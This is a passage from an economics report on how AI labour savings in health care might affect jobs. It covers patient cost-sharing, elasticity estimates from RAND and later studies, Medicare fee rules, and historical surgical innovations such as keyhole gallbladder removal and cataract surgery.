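| Still within the deductible (the amount a patient pays each year before cover starts) | $100 | $85 | −15% |
| 20% co-insurance | $20 | $17 | −15% |
| Flat $30 co-payment | $30 | $30 | none |
| Already at the yearly limit on out-of-pocket costs | $0 | $0 | none |

With co-insurance, the patient pays a percentage of the price, so a price cut lowers their payment in proportion, though a saving of 3 dollars may be too small to notice. A flat co-payment stays the same however large the saving.

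The elasticity usually taken from the RAND experiment, a randomized trial of insurance plans, is 0.2. It implies that patients in the top two rows would use about 3 per cent more care and that the others would use no more. If 60 per cent of a clinic's patients are in those two rows, volume rises by about 2 per cent. This offsets very little of the staffing reduction from a 30 per cent cut in hours per patient.

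Medicare patients generally owe 20 per cent of the fee for a doctor's services, but many have extra insurance that pays it for them, which puts them in the bottom row. The number of patients who pay nothing may grow. Under the final 2027 payment rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, certain groups of doctors and hospitals can reduce or drop these charges for many services from April 2027. These groups, called accountable care organizations, are responsible for the cost and quality of their patients' care and keep part of what they save. One that saved money with AI could use it to make visits free, a rare case in which a provider's lower costs would directly lower the patient's price. That would also be a far bigger change in price than a cut from 20 dollars to 17.

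### Time as a price

Ray, Chari and colleagues (2015) estimated in *Opportunity Costs of Ambulatory Medical Care in the United States* that an average visit also takes about two hours of the patient's time, including 37 minutes of travel. They valued that time at 43 dollars, more than the average patient paid out of pocket. For someone with a flat 30 dollar co-payment, the total cost of a visit is therefore about 73 dollars, and a clinic that saved the patient an hour would cut it by about 20 dollars without changing its fee.

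The effect of time on demand is easiest to see where care is free. Martin and Smith (1999), in *Rationing by Waiting Lists*, studied planned surgery in England's National Health Service, where patients pay nothing but have to wait. A 1 per cent cut in waiting time raised demand by roughly 0.2 per cent. Jan Acton's 1975 study of New York patients found a similar or slightly larger response to travel time among people who used private doctors, and a much larger one, approaching 1 per cent, among users of free public clinics. It makes sense that people respond more to time when they don't pay a fee.

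With the English figure, a clinic that cut its waiting time by a fifth would see about 4 or 5 per cent more demand. If hours per patient fell by 30 per cent, the clinic would need 43 per cent more demand to keep total hours the same. At an elasticity of 0.2, that would take an 83 per cent cut in waiting, say from six months to one. The estimate comes from much smaller changes in waiting time, so this is only a rough guide to scale.

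The effect on buyers also depends on which hours AI saves. Note-taking software has not clearly shortened consultations. Software that fills cancelled appointments or reads a scan the same day would do more to reduce the time it takes patients to get care, even if it saved staff less work.

### When the fee stays fixed and the cost falls

If the fee doesn't change, the saving goes to the provider. Suppose Medicare pays 100 dollars for a service that costs 100 dollars to provide, counting the doctor's normal pay, and AI cuts the cost to 85 dollars. The provider now makes 15 dollars on each service. The incentive to do more is the same as if Medicare had raised the fee to 115 dollars and the cost had stayed at 100. So evidence on how doctors respond to fee changes can be used in place of evidence on AI, which is much scarcer.

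The best-known estimate comes from Clemens and Gottlieb's earlier paper, *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* (2014). Medicare adjusts its fees for local costs, and in 1997 it merged its 210 payment areas into 89. The merger raised fees for doctors whose area joined a more expensive one and cut them for doctors whose area joined a cheaper one, for reasons unrelated to their patients' health. Where fees rose by 2 per cent, doctors provided about 3 per cent more care, a supply elasticity of 1.5. Elective procedures such as cataract surgery responded much more than less discretionary care. Non-radiologists also did more MRI scans, which suggests that higher fees encouraged them to invest in equipment.

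In the example, if the effective fee rises by 15 per cent and the supply elasticity is 1.5, providers supply about 23 per cent more care. Each unit takes 30 per cent fewer hours, so total hours fall by 14 per cent, compared with 28 per cent when the whole saving went into lowering the price and only patients' demand responded. For insured care, then, a saving that stays with the provider may protect more jobs than one that reaches the patient. Some jobs would still be lost, because keeping hours steady would take a supply elasticity of about 2.6.

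The 14 per cent estimate may be too high. The fee changes in 1997 were mostly a few per cent, and doctors may respond differently to a 15 per cent jump. Those changes altered the reward for treating Medicare patients, so some of the extra care may have come at the expense of other patients, whereas AI lowers the cost of treating everyone. When a doctor is on a salary, the hospital receives the margin, and it has to use the money to lengthen clinic lists before doctors can treat more patients.

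Other studies find that doctors respond to lower fees by providing more care. A lower fee makes each extra patient less worthwhile, but it also means a doctor must treat more patients to earn the same income, and for some doctors the second effect is larger. In *Physician Response to Medicare Fee Reductions*, Winnie Yip (1998) found that after Medicare cut its fee for bypass operations, the heart surgeons who stood to lose most performed more bypasses on both Medicare and privately insured patients, and recovered about 70 per cent of the income they would have lost. Jacobson, Earle and colleagues (2010) found that after Medicare cut what it paid for chemotherapy drugs in 2005, lung cancer patients became more likely to receive chemotherapy, and doctors moved towards the drugs that still paid well.

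If that behaviour also works in reverse, a higher margin would lead doctors to do less, and headcount would fall by more than the hours AI saves. Medicare's actuaries have traditionally taken a middle position, assuming that doctors recover about 30 per cent of a fee cut by increasing volume but don't reduce volume when fees rise. For most services, Clemens and Gottlieb's estimate seems the better guide because it covers the whole range of care, rather than one operation that made up a large part of a surgeon's income. But a specialist who depends on a single procedure for income may well behave like Yip's surgeons.

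Payers can also end up paying for the software on top of the old fee. In July 2026, CMS proposed adding ten billing codes for algorithms that analyse laboratory tests to the doctors' fee schedule, according to the American Medical Association's *2027 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Proposed Rule Summary* (2026). The regional contractors that handle Medicare's claims would set the prices. When a payer buys the algorithm separately and leaves the doctor's fee unchanged, the service costs the payer more, even if the doctor needs less time.

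### Medicare's efficiency adjustment

Since January 2026, Medicare has had a rule that takes back part of doctors' presumed productivity gains. Medicare gives each service a number of relative value units for the doctor's work, the costs of running the practice and malpractice insurance, then adjusts them for local costs. It multiplies the total by a dollar amount called the conversion factor to get the fee, as CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026) explains.

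For services that doctors don't bill by time, the efficiency adjustment cuts both the work units and the minutes Medicare assumes the procedure itself takes by 2.5 per cent. According to Davis (2025), in *A Halloween “treat”*, CMS reasons that procedures, scans and diagnostic tests should get quicker as they become more common, doctors gain experience and technology improves. *Doing more for less*, a journal article on hernia surgery, reports that CMS also thinks the old time estimates were too high, because they came from surveys that few doctors answer, and those who do may be biased.

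CMS arrived at 2.5 per cent by adding up five years of the productivity adjustments in the Medicare Economic Index, its measure of doctors' practice costs. Those adjustments track productivity in the economy as a whole, so the figure does not measure how much faster doctors had become. Newer data would have given 3.6 per cent, but CMS chose the lower figure as a cautious start (Franco and Crossan, 2025, *CMS Releases CY 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule*).

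The exemptions cover office visits, care management, mental health care, maternity care, physical therapy, services on Medicare's telehealth list, and services new in 2026. About 7,700 billing codes remain, which the AMA's *2026 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Final Rule* (2025) puts at 91 per cent of doctors' services. That percentage counts codes, though, and the exempt codes include the everyday office visit. The same summary estimates the effect on most specialties at about 1 per cent of their Medicare pay. CMS plans to repeat the adjustment every three years, next in 2029.

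The adjustment passes on little of the saving from AI and is poorly targeted. In the running example, AI cuts the cost of a service by 15 per cent. If the doctor's work makes up half the fee, the adjustment lowers the fee by 1.25 per cent, a pass-through of about 8 per cent. Four rounds of the same size, the last in 2035, would raise the pass-through to about a third. A specialty that AI hasn't helped gets the same cut, while office visits, which account for most of the time that AI note-taking saves, are exempt. Medicare as a whole doesn't spend less either, because a budget neutrality rule makes CMS return the money by raising the conversion factor for every service.

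Doctors' organisations objected loudly. Their best evidence is a study of 1.7 million operations, which the AMA's *Understanding the Medicare Physician Fee Schedule 2026* cites. Operating times rose 3.1 per cent between 2019 and 2023, and 90 per cent of the 249 procedures took as long as before or longer. The American College of Surgeons, whose own staff worked on the study, adds that patients became more complex over those years. The study is strong evidence against the claim that surgeons have sped up, but weaker evidence against the claim that Medicare's time estimates were too high all along, since a procedure can get slower and still take less time than Medicare pays for.

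In a letter to Congress, 34 medical organisations argued that experienced doctors may work faster but also take on the hardest cases, and that payment should reflect difficulty as well as time. The AMA complains that outsiders can't easily reproduce the 2.5 per cent because the government keeps overwriting the underlying data. It also objects that hospitals, which face a productivity deduction too, have it taken from a yearly increase for inflation that doctors don't get, which seems a fair point. CMS replied, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians criticize CMS’ efficiency adjustment*, that overpaying for procedures means underpaying for primary care, and that the gap will widen "as digital tools and automation accelerate efficiency gains in some specialties."

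### Medicare fees in 2027

Medicare's conversion factor for most doctors falls 2.31 per cent, from $33.40 in 2026 to $32.63 in 2027 (Blake, *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors*, 2026). The fall comes mainly from the end of a one-year 2.5 per cent increase that Congress granted for 2026, not from Medicare collecting the gains from AI (KFF, *Medicare Physician Payments*, 2026). Removing that increase brings the factor down to $32.59. A 0.25 per cent rise that the law requires and a 0.12 per cent cut for budget neutrality then bring it to $32.63 (Kent, *The 2027 physician fee schedule final rule*). Congress could still restore the money.

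Little of this saving reaches patients. For a service worth two relative value units, one of them for the doctor's work, Medicare paid $64.69 in 2025. With the efficiency adjustment, it pays $65.97 in 2026 and $64.44 in 2027, ignoring local adjustments and changes to the other unit. A patient who owes 20 per cent pays $12.94 in 2025, $13.19 in 2026 and $12.89 in 2027. The five-cent drop from 2025 to 2027 is too small to lead anyone to book a scan.

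The change is larger for the practice because its costs keep rising. In July CMS projected that they would grow 2.5 per cent in 2027, which leaves the conversion factor about 4.7 per cent lower relative to costs, and doctors generally can't bill Medicare patients for the difference. AI note-taking cut clinicians' total working time by about 2 per cent in the largest study. If clinicians' time is half of a practice's costs, that saves around 1 per cent of its costs, before paying for the software. Such a practice has no new margin to spend on seeing more patients. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, has warned that the widening gap between costs and fees could lead doctors to see fewer Medicare patients or leave the programme.

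## Estimate how far demand responds

The break-even elasticity is how strongly buyers must respond to lower prices for employment to hold steady. To judge whether they will, you need an estimate of the price elasticity of demand, and for most services nobody has one. Health care is the exception. Economists have measured how patients respond to price for half a century, twice in large randomized experiments, and most of their estimates lie between 0.1 and 0.5. Headcount can't grow if demand responds this weakly, because the break-even elasticity is never below 1. The main reason these estimates might not apply to AI is that nearly all of them measure what happens when prices change for some people but not others, whereas AI could lower the price for a whole market at once.

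### The RAND experiment

Between 1974 and 1982 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, insured about 5,800 people in six parts of the country and assigned each family a plan at random. Some families got all their care free, while others paid 25, 50 or 95 per cent of every bill until they reached a yearly cap that depended on income and never exceeded 1,000 dollars. Random assignment matters because people who expect to be ill tend to buy generous insurance, so comparing people who chose their own plans would mix up the effect of cheap care with the effect of being sick.

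Willard Manning, Joseph Newhouse and colleagues reported in the *American Economic Review* in 1987 that families on the 95 per cent plan spent 31 per cent less than families with free care. An ordinary elasticity can't describe that gap because a percentage rise from a price of zero is undefined. Economists instead use an arc elasticity, which divides each change by the average of the two values. Spending falls from 100 to 69, a change of 31 on an average of 84.5, or 37 per cent. The price rises from 0 to 95, a change of 95 on an average of 47.5, or 200 per cent. The elasticity is 37 / 200, a little under 0.2.

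This formula counts any rise from zero as 200 per cent, so the same fall in spending would give the same elasticity if the patients had paid 10 per cent of the bill instead of 95.

RAND had to calculate its own figure of 0.2 less directly because of the cap. A family on the 95 per cent plan that reached its cap in May paid nothing for the rest of the year, so its average price was far below 95 per cent. Emmett Keeler and John Rolph, two of the RAND researchers, grouped the bills into episodes of treatment and measured how often families began an episode while still far from the cap. They used those rates to simulate what families would spend if they paid a fixed share of every bill with no cap. Comparing the simulated plans gave elasticities of about 0.2. The method assumes that families consider only what they would pay today and ignore the chance that care will be free by autumn.

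### Why one number can't describe an insurance plan

Aviva Aron-Dine, Liran Einav and Amy Finkelstein (2013) reanalysed the original data in *The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, Three Decades Later*. Of the people RAND offered free care, 88 per cent joined and stayed to the end, against 63 per cent of those offered the plan that made patients pay 95 per cent of their bills. If the people who refused or left were those who expected large bills, the comparison exaggerates how much price matters. People on the 95 per cent plan also had less reason to send in their bills, since they would get back only five cents on the dollar. The economists still concluded that patients respond to price, but they were much less sure by how much.

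Their larger objection was to using a single elasticity at all. Suppose a plan has a 1,000 dollar deductible and free care after that, and a patient who has spent nothing by March is considering a 150 dollar visit. She would pay 150 dollars that day, but an operation booked for October will take her past the deductible anyway, so the visit adds nothing to what she pays over the year. Her healthy neighbour, on the same plan, would pay an extra 150 dollars over the year. Anyone applying an elasticity of 0.2 to this plan first has to decide which of these prices people respond to, and the forecast depends heavily on that choice.

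Brot-Goldberg, Chandra and colleagues (2017), in *What Does a Deductible Do?*, studied a large American firm that moved all its staff from free care to a high-deductible plan with the same doctors and services. On average the new plan paid 76 per cent of the bills, and the firm put money into employees' health accounts to make up for the rest. Spending fell by 11.8 to 13.8 per cent. Nearly all of the fall came in months when people were still under their deductible, and in those months they spent 42 per cent less than similar people had before the switch. The sickest quarter cut back too, in the first year and again in the second, although they were almost certain to exceed the deductible later in the year.

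For the same employees on the same plan, the arc elasticity is about 0.07 over the whole year and about 0.27 over the months under the deductible.

The firm's staff had high incomes and an online tool for comparing doctors' prices, so conditions for shopping around were close to ideal. They didn't shop around, and only 4 per cent called themselves active users of the tool. Instead they got less care, including preventive care as well as scans of doubtful value. So a clinic that uses AI to charge less than its neighbours may not attract many of their insured patients, even those paying the full price.

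Demand also depends on how long people expect a price to last. *Intertemporal Substitution in Health Care Demand* uses the RAND data to compare families who had free care all along with families who reached their cap and had free care only until the end of the year. The second group spent more per month because they knew the price would go back up. Demand was about twice as sensitive to temporary price changes as to lasting ones. A price cut from AI would presumably last, so estimates based on temporary changes are likely to overstate the response to it.

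### Estimates since RAND

In 2008 Oregon had money to add about 10,000 low-income adults to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor Americans, and nearly 90,000 signed up. The state drew names by lottery, creating a second randomized experiment. Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues (2012) reported in *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* that Medicaid raised people's health spending by about 25 per cent in the first year. A later study of the same lottery found about 40 per cent more visits to emergency departments. Since the price fell almost to zero, the arc elasticity for spending is only about 0.11. But the uninsured had rarely paid their bills in full, so the true fall in price was smaller than it looks.

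Amanda Kowalski's estimate is far higher, an elasticity of 1.49 for the median person, according to Ellis, Martins and Zhu (2017) in *Health care demand elasticities by type of service*. Kowalski studied families of at least four people who shared a deductible. When a child breaks an arm, the emergency bill can push the whole family past the deductible, and the parents' care gets cheaper for the rest of the year. If the parents then see more doctors, the lower price is the likely reason, unless the accident itself changed their need for care.

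There are two reasons not to carry that figure over to AI. First, the lower price disappears in January, so families have a reason to bring care forward. Second, the median person spends little, while a small group of sick people accounts for most of the spending, and Ellis and colleagues found that sicker people respond less.

Ellis and colleagues' own study is the most useful one for judging a particular service, because it covers 171 million months of insurance records from 73 large employers. Patients usually pay a smaller share of their bills later in the year, as they pass their deductibles. But a patient's own share falls because the patient has been ill, so it isn't a clean measure of price. The study instead used the average share that coworkers on the same plan paid in the same month, and compared each person's spending across the months of one year. Across all care, the elasticity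 was 0.44.

| Service | Price elasticity |
|---|---|
| Prescription drugs | 0.44 |
| Specialist visits | 0.32 |
| MRI scans | 0.29 |
| Mental health and substance abuse | 0.26 |
| Mammograms | 0.11 |
| Maternity care | 0.09 |
| Emergency departments | 0.04 |
| Preventive visits | 0.02 |

The order is about what one would expect, since people can put off a specialist visit or skip a prescription but don't compare prices in an emergency. The bottom row is less informative than it looks, because from 2010 American law made most insurers cover preventive care free, so patients' prices changed little for much of the period.

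The ranking of the estimates is more reliable than their sizes. A common alternative way of handling months with no spending lowers the significant estimates by 21 to 38 per cent, which would put the overall figure at roughly 0.3. A different assumption about which price patients expect raises the estimate for hospital stays from 0.30 to an implausible 2.35. The estimate for surgery has the wrong sign, because almost anyone who has an operation passes the deductible whatever the month. The method also captures only responses within a single year. Ellis and colleagues warn that it may miss slower adjustments, which would make the estimates too low, but the RAND evidence on short-lasting prices suggests that they are too high.

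The newest estimate comes from Japan and is lower still. In October 2022 the government raised the share of the bill that better-off people aged 75 and over pay from 10 to 20 per cent. Kusama, Tamada and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of cost-sharing rate increment on the expenditure of outpatient care*, compared 22,013 of them with 104,461 people whose share stayed at 10 per cent. Out-of-pocket payments rose by 60 per cent rather than doubling, because the increase was temporarily capped, and outpatient spending fell by 7 per cent. This gives an elasticity of 0.11 overall, 0.14 for visits to doctors and 0.08 for prescriptions. The change for dentists was too small to distinguish from zero. Patients knew the rise was coming, and some probably moved visits into September. When Kusama and colleagues left out the two months on either side of the change, the estimated fall was 4 per cent.

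### When the price changes for everyone

All of these studies follow patients while doctors and hospitals stay as they were. One employer changing its insurance, or 10,000 people in Oregon winning a lottery, is too small a change to lead anyone to build a hospital. A change that reaches the whole market can also alter what providers do. The best evidence on that is Finkelstein's *The Aggregate Effects of Health Insurance* (2007), which studied the arrival of Medicare.

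In 1963 only a quarter of older Americans had good hospital insurance. After Medicare began paying in July 1966, almost all of them did. Coverage rose most where it had been lowest. In New England about half of older people already had good insurance, but in Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee only 12 per cent did. If Medicare increased hospital care, hospitals in those four states should have started to grow faster relative to New England's when the program began. Until 1965 they had been growing more slowly than New England's or at the same rate. After that they grew faster in admissions, beds, staff and spending.

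Finkelstein estimated that Medicare raised total hospital spending by 37 per cent in its first five years. The RAND results imply that a person who goes from no insurance to a Medicare-like policy uses 37 per cent more hospital care (the same figure by coincidence). Three-quarters of older people made that move, so spending for the group would rise by 28 per cent. Older people accounted for a fifth of hospital spending, so the total would rise by only 5.6 per cent, less than a sixth of Finkelstein's estimate. RAND didn't enrol anyone aged 62 or over, but older patients would have to be extraordinarily sensitive to price to explain the gap.

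About half of the rise came from new hospitals. Medicare brought in enough paying patients to justify the fixed cost of opening a hospital, which a small change in insurance could not do. Hospitals may also have bought equipment they could not have justified before and then used it on younger patients too. Finkelstein's evidence for this second effect is only suggestive, because the records of cardiac units begin after Medicare did. The evidence is that open-heart surgery and cardiac intensive care reached the poorly insured regions faster than older technologies had.

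Finkelstein's preferred estimate is that Medicare raised hospital employment by 41 per cent and payroll by 48 per cent in five years. These figures leave out most doctors, because hospitals did not employ them directly. Admissions rose by 32 per cent, so hospitals also used more staff for each patient. The estimated rise in employment is 19 per cent from tracking individual hospitals, which misses new ones, and 41 to 45 per cent from adding up all the hospitals in each local market.

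An AI saving that lowers the price at every clinic resembles Medicare more than the Oregon lottery, so an individual estimate is probably too low for the long run. But multiplying it by six would overstate the response. Medicare cut the price of a hospital stay from the full bill to almost nothing for three-quarters of older people, while the running example of a 30 per cent cut in hours lowers the price by 15 per cent. Medicare also paid hospitals generously, so every new patient brought in more revenue. A price cut reduces revenue per patient, and a hospital that passes on its whole saving has no extra margin to build with. Because a new unit has fixed costs, a small rise in patients may not lead any hospital to open one, while a large rise may lead dozens to do so. However, AI might make small clinics cheaper to open and run, which would encourage new ones in a way that Medicare did not.

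### Which estimates would let headcount grow

Multiplying RAND's 0.2 by the ratio of Finkelstein's result to the RAND prediction gives a market-wide elasticity of about 1.3. This is a crude estimate, but no better one is readily available. The table compares it with the other estimates, assuming throughout that AI cuts hours per unit by 30 per cent and that patients get the whole saving as a lower price.

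| Source of the estimate | Elasticity | Headcount if labour is half the cost | Headcount if labour is the whole cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older patients in Japan | 0.11 | −29% | −27% |
| RAND experiment | 0.2 | −28% | −25% |
| MRI scans, US employers | 0.29 | −27% | −22% |
| All care, US employers | 0.44 | −25% | −18% |
| Arrival of Medicare, scaled from RAND | 1.3 | −14% | +11% |
| Relatives of injured patients | 1.49 | −11% | +19% |

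An elasticity of 0.44 is too low for headcount to grow at any labour share or pass-through, so for the first four rows the only open question is how many jobs are lost. With an elasticity of 1.3, headcount grows only if the labour share of cost times pass-through is above about 0.8. A talking therapy with few overheads might meet that condition if the therapist passed on nearly all of the saving. A hospital scan would fall far short, because much of its cost is the machine, building and billing office.

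Health care forecasters should therefore run the formula twice, with an elasticity of about 0.2 for the first year or two and about 1.3 for a period long enough for providers to open and expand. If headcount falls in both cases, a forecast of job losses is fairly safe, considering only the effects of price. If it falls in the first and rises in the second, the outcome depends on whether new providers can enter, which licences and budgets often limit.

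### Where nobody has measured it

For most services outside medicine, there is no estimate of how far demand responds to price. Insurers record the price and quantity of every scan, but law firms and translators keep their fees private. People use proxies instead, and each can mislead.

A waiting list shows that more people want a service than can get it now, but staffing needs depend on how many new people seek it each month. Suppose a clinic treats 100 patients a month, gets 100 new referrals a month and has 600 people waiting. If AI cuts hours per patient by 30 per cent, the same staff can treat 143 a month and clear the list in about 14 months. The clinic will then have staff for 143 patients a month but only 100 referrals, plus any extra demand the shorter wait brings. Lists also include people who will never use the service. In Oregon, only about 30 per cent of the people whose names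 the state drew ended up enrolled. Many never sent back the form, and about half of those who did didn't qualify.

Surveys of unmet need also count people who went without a service for reasons other than price. In Oregon, the people who signed up were poor and uninsured, and had about as much unmet need as any group in a rich country. When care became almost free, their spending rose by 25 per cent. In the running example, sales would have to rise by 43 per cent to keep everyone employed, after a price cut of only 15 per cent. Demand for mental health care also responds weakly to price, with an elasticity of 0.26 among insured employees, although advocates often describe the unmet need as enormous.

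Comparing prices between places can give a misleading estimate. If town A pays 20 per cent less for a service than town B and buys 10 per cent more of it, the elasticity seems to be about 0.5. But town B may be expensive because its people want the service more, in which case their stronger demand hides part of the effect of the higher price and the estimate is too low. It may also be expensive because its providers are better. Dunn, in *Health Insurance and the Demand for Medical Care*, avoided this problem by using the prices that insurers and providers negotiate with each other. These affect what patients pay, but patients never see them, so they are less likely to reflect how much patients want care. The estimate was about 0.20, the same as RAND's. Someone comparing lawyers' fees in two cities has no similar negotiated prices to use.

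Estimates of elasticity based on past price falls in the same service are usually too high. If the real price of a service fell by 20 per cent over a decade and people bought 30 per cent more, the implied elasticity would be 1.18, which would mean more jobs in a service made entirely of labour. But if incomes also grew by 10 per cent, and demand rises in step with income, the price fall explains only about 18 of those 30 points. The elasticity is then 0.75, which would mean fewer jobs. Bessen's cloth and steel figures are a reason to lower the estimate further, because demand had become less elastic by the time the price was low.

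These substitutes can help decide whether the elasticity is plausibly above the break-even value, but they can't measure it to one decimal place. Where they give different estimates, using a range in the formula is better than picking one.

Researchers have rated nearly every occupation for its exposure to AI. The best-known study, from 2023, estimated that about 19 per cent of American workers could see at least half of their tasks affected. These ratings leave out elasticity, or how far buyers respond to price, and no statistical agency publishes that figure. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, keeps returning to elasticity because of this gap. He argues that it can make employment rise in one job and fall in another with the same exposure score. Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to gather more real-time economic data, according to *Will we know when AI is taking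 our jobs?* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026). Yank-Jacobs notes that the monthly figures governments publish now can show that the technology sector lost 57,000 jobs in a year, but not whether AI was the cause.

A business can fill part of the gap by charging a lower price in randomly chosen places and counting the orders. The result will overstate the response for the whole occupation, because some of the new customers will have come from competitors, whose staff then have less work. Asking new customers whether they would otherwise have bought from a competitor or not bought at all gives a rough idea of how much to subtract.

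## Compare with medical technologies that cut labour per patient

Several medical technologies have cut the labour or cost of treating each patient, and their histories let you check a forecast without estimating an elasticity. Each comparison needs four figures from before and after the change: labour or cost per patient, the number of patients, total spending, and the number of people in the occupation. Writers who cite these cases as good news for jobs often give only the number of patients.

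That number is still useful for working out how large a cut in hours per patient the growth could have offset. If the number of patients rises to v times its old level, total hours stay the same when hours per patient fall by 1 − 1/v. An operation that becomes twice as common can offset a 50 per cent cut, and one that becomes a fifth more common can offset a cut of about 17 per cent.

### Gallbladder removal

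Until the late 1980s, surgeons removed a diseased gallbladder through a long cut in the abdomen, and patients spent days in hospital and weeks recovering. In keyhole surgery, surgeons instead pass a camera and instruments through small openings. Legorreta, Silber and colleagues (1993) measured the effect of keyhole surgery in *Increased cholecystectomy rate after the introduction of laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, using the records of an American health maintenance organization (HMO), an insurer that covers care from its own network of doctors. Between 1988 and 1992, the cost of each operation fell 25 per cent. The number of operations per 1,000 members rose 59 per cent, from 1.35 to 2.15, and total spending on gallbladder disease rose 11 per cent.

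Surgery in general had not become more common. The plan's rate of appendix removals barely changed. Hernia repairs, which patients can also put off, rose only from 2.01 to 2.19 per 1,000, a change small enough that it could be due to chance.

HMO members typically paid little of the bill, so a lower cost gave them little reason to have surgery. That makes it hard to treat the 25 per cent lower cost and 59 per cent more operations as evidence of an elasticity of about 1.6, which would be above break-even for a service made of labour alone. *Cholecystectomy also on rise in Alberta*, a letter from Canadian doctors, gives a more convincing explanation for the extra operations. The largest increase there was among young women, who may have been unwilling to take time away from their jobs or families for the old operation. If so, part of the rise was a backlog, and the rate would settle once surgeons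 had cleared it.

Other places had smaller increases. According to AIHW, Australia's health statistics agency, gallbladder removals rose 24 per cent in Australia and 17 per cent in Canada within two years of the new method's introduction, after years of steady rates. Public programmes in both countries spent slightly less in total, because the savings from shorter stays outweighed the cost of the extra operations. Among older Americans on Medicare, the rate rose 22 per cent between 1989 and 1993. Insurance type probably doesn't explain the gap, since Chernew, Fendrick and Hirth (1997) found in *Managed care and medical technology* that keyhole gallbladder surgery spread about as fast in HMOs as in the general population.

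Even the American plan's 59 per cent increase meant little extra work for each surgeon. The United States had about 7 general surgeons per 100,000 people in those years. If the whole country had operated at the plan's rates, each surgeon would have removed 31 gallbladders a year instead of 19. That is one more a month, too few for any hospital to need another surgeon.

### New patients and old ones

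The economists David Cutler and Mark McClellan distinguish two effects of a new treatment in *Is Technological Change In Medicine Worth It?* (2001). Treatment substitution occurs when doctors use the new method on patients they would have treated anyway. Treatment expansion occurs when people who would have gone untreated now get care. In Legorreta's plan, about 1.35 of the 2.15 operations per 1,000 members were substitution and the other 0.80 were expansion.

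If the new method takes less labour, substitution reduces total hours and only expansion can make up the loss. A job forecast therefore needs an estimate of how many untreated people would come forward. That number is close to zero for a condition that doctors already treat in everyone, such as a heart attack. Substitution added work in heart attack care because the newer treatments were more intensive. About 10 per cent of Medicare's heart attack patients had a surgical procedure or a catheter examination of the heart in 1984, and more than half did by 1998. The number of patients fell by 10 per cent, yet spending rose from 3.0 to 4.8 billion dollars in constant prices.

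The extra work may also go to a different occupation. In angioplasty, a cardiologist opens a blocked artery with a balloon, often sparing the patient a bypass operation by a heart surgeon. In *Technological Development and Medical Productivity*, Cutler and Huckman found that the spread of angioplasty through New York State raised total costs even though each procedure cost less than a bypass. Savings from replacing bypasses offset only 10 to 20 per cent of the increase. Cardiologists gained most of the work, and heart surgeons lost some of theirs. Treatment for depression doubled in the 1990s after drugs like Prozac arrived, but the number of therapists did not have to double because the drugs partly replaced psychotherapy.

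### Cataract surgery

In the late 1960s, removing a cataract, a clouding of the eye's lens, required three nights in hospital, down from a week a few decades earlier. By the late 1990s, surgeons did it in under half an hour and sent the patient home the same day. Cutler and McClellan report that the full cost of an operation hardly changed in real terms over the same period, because fees rose as the hours fell.

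In Olmsted County, Minnesota, the rate of cataract surgery among people over 65 nearly quadrupled between 1980 and 1994 (Shapiro, Shapiro and Wilcox, *Measuring the Value of Cataract Surgery*, 2001). The cost per operation stayed roughly flat, so total spending must have grown about as fast as the number of operations.

Cataract surgery, often cited as an example of the Jevons paradox, grew even though its price did not fall. The operation became much better for patients. Before surgeons began implanting artificial lenses in the late 1970s, patients needed thick glasses that magnified what the operated eye saw. That eye could not then work together with a good one, so surgeons often waited until both eyes were bad. Implants removed this reason to wait. In the Danish city of Aarhus, 69 per cent of the eyes operated on in 1980 had vision of 20/200 or worse, the American threshold for legal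 blindness, compared with 28 per cent in 1992.

Ward nurses, by contrast, lost all their cataract work. The number of patients nearly quadrupled, but none stayed overnight.

### Joint replacement

Peter Cram and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2012 that annual knee replacements among Medicare patients rose 162 per cent between 1991 and 2010, from 93,230 to 243,802. Part of the increase came from a growing number of older people, but the rate per 10,000 enrollees also doubled, from 31 to 62. The average hospital stay fell from 7.9 days in the first four years to 3.5 in the last four.

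Total hospital days for knee replacement, the number of operations multiplied by the average stay, measure the work on the wards. They rose by about 16 per cent overall but fell by about 12 per cent per enrollee. Demand grew roughly enough to offset the shorter stays, and the ageing population accounted for all of the net growth. Some nursing and physiotherapy moved to rehabilitation centres and patients' homes, so hospital days overstate the labour saved. Medicare's total spending on the operation rose, because payments per operation fell by far less than the 62 per cent needed to offset the extra volume, but part of the money went to implant makers.

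These are the labour savings that each increase could have absorbed:

| Case | Rise in operations per head | Largest cut in hours per patient it could absorb |
|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder, Canada, two years | 17% | 15% |
| Gallbladder, Australia, two years | 24% | 19% |
| Gallbladder, American HMO, 1988–92 | 59% | 37% |
| Knee replacement, Medicare, 1991–2010 | 99% | 50% |
| Cataract, Olmsted County over-65s, 1980–94 | nearly 300% | almost 75% |

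The 30 per cent cut in hours used as the running example for AI would fall within the range of the last three rows, though the reduction for knees took two decades.

### Did the number of surgeons grow?

If more operations created jobs for surgeons, there should be more surgeons per person. The main American counts come from *A longitudinal analysis of the general surgery workforce in the United States* (2008) and, for eye care, from Seminara's summary of a later study in *Trends in the U.S. Eye Care Workforce*. Ophthalmologists are doctors who operate on eyes, while optometrists test sight, prescribe glasses and look after many patients before and after surgery.

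| Occupation | Years | Number per 100,000 people | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General surgeons | 1981–2005 | 7.68 to 5.69 | −26% |
| Ophthalmologists | 1995–2017 | 6.30 to 5.68 | −10% |
| Optometrists | 1990–2017 | 11.06 to 16.16 | +46% |

General surgeons took up keyhole surgery in the middle of their period, and their number in the country fell from 17,394 at the start to 16,662 at the end. HealthDay's *Number of U.S. General Surgeons in Decline* (2008) gives a count of 17,922 for 2001, so the absolute number fell only in the last few years. It would be wrong to blame keyhole surgery, because gallbladders are a small part of the job, drugs had removed the need for most ulcer operations, and more trainees went on to narrower specialties that the count leaves out. About 1,000 new general surgeons entered the field each year throughout, according to KFF Health News' *Number of General Surgeons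 in U.S. Declined by 26% Since 1981*, which suggests that training places, not demand, set the number. Still, this case is not evidence that a cheaper operation creates jobs for surgeons.

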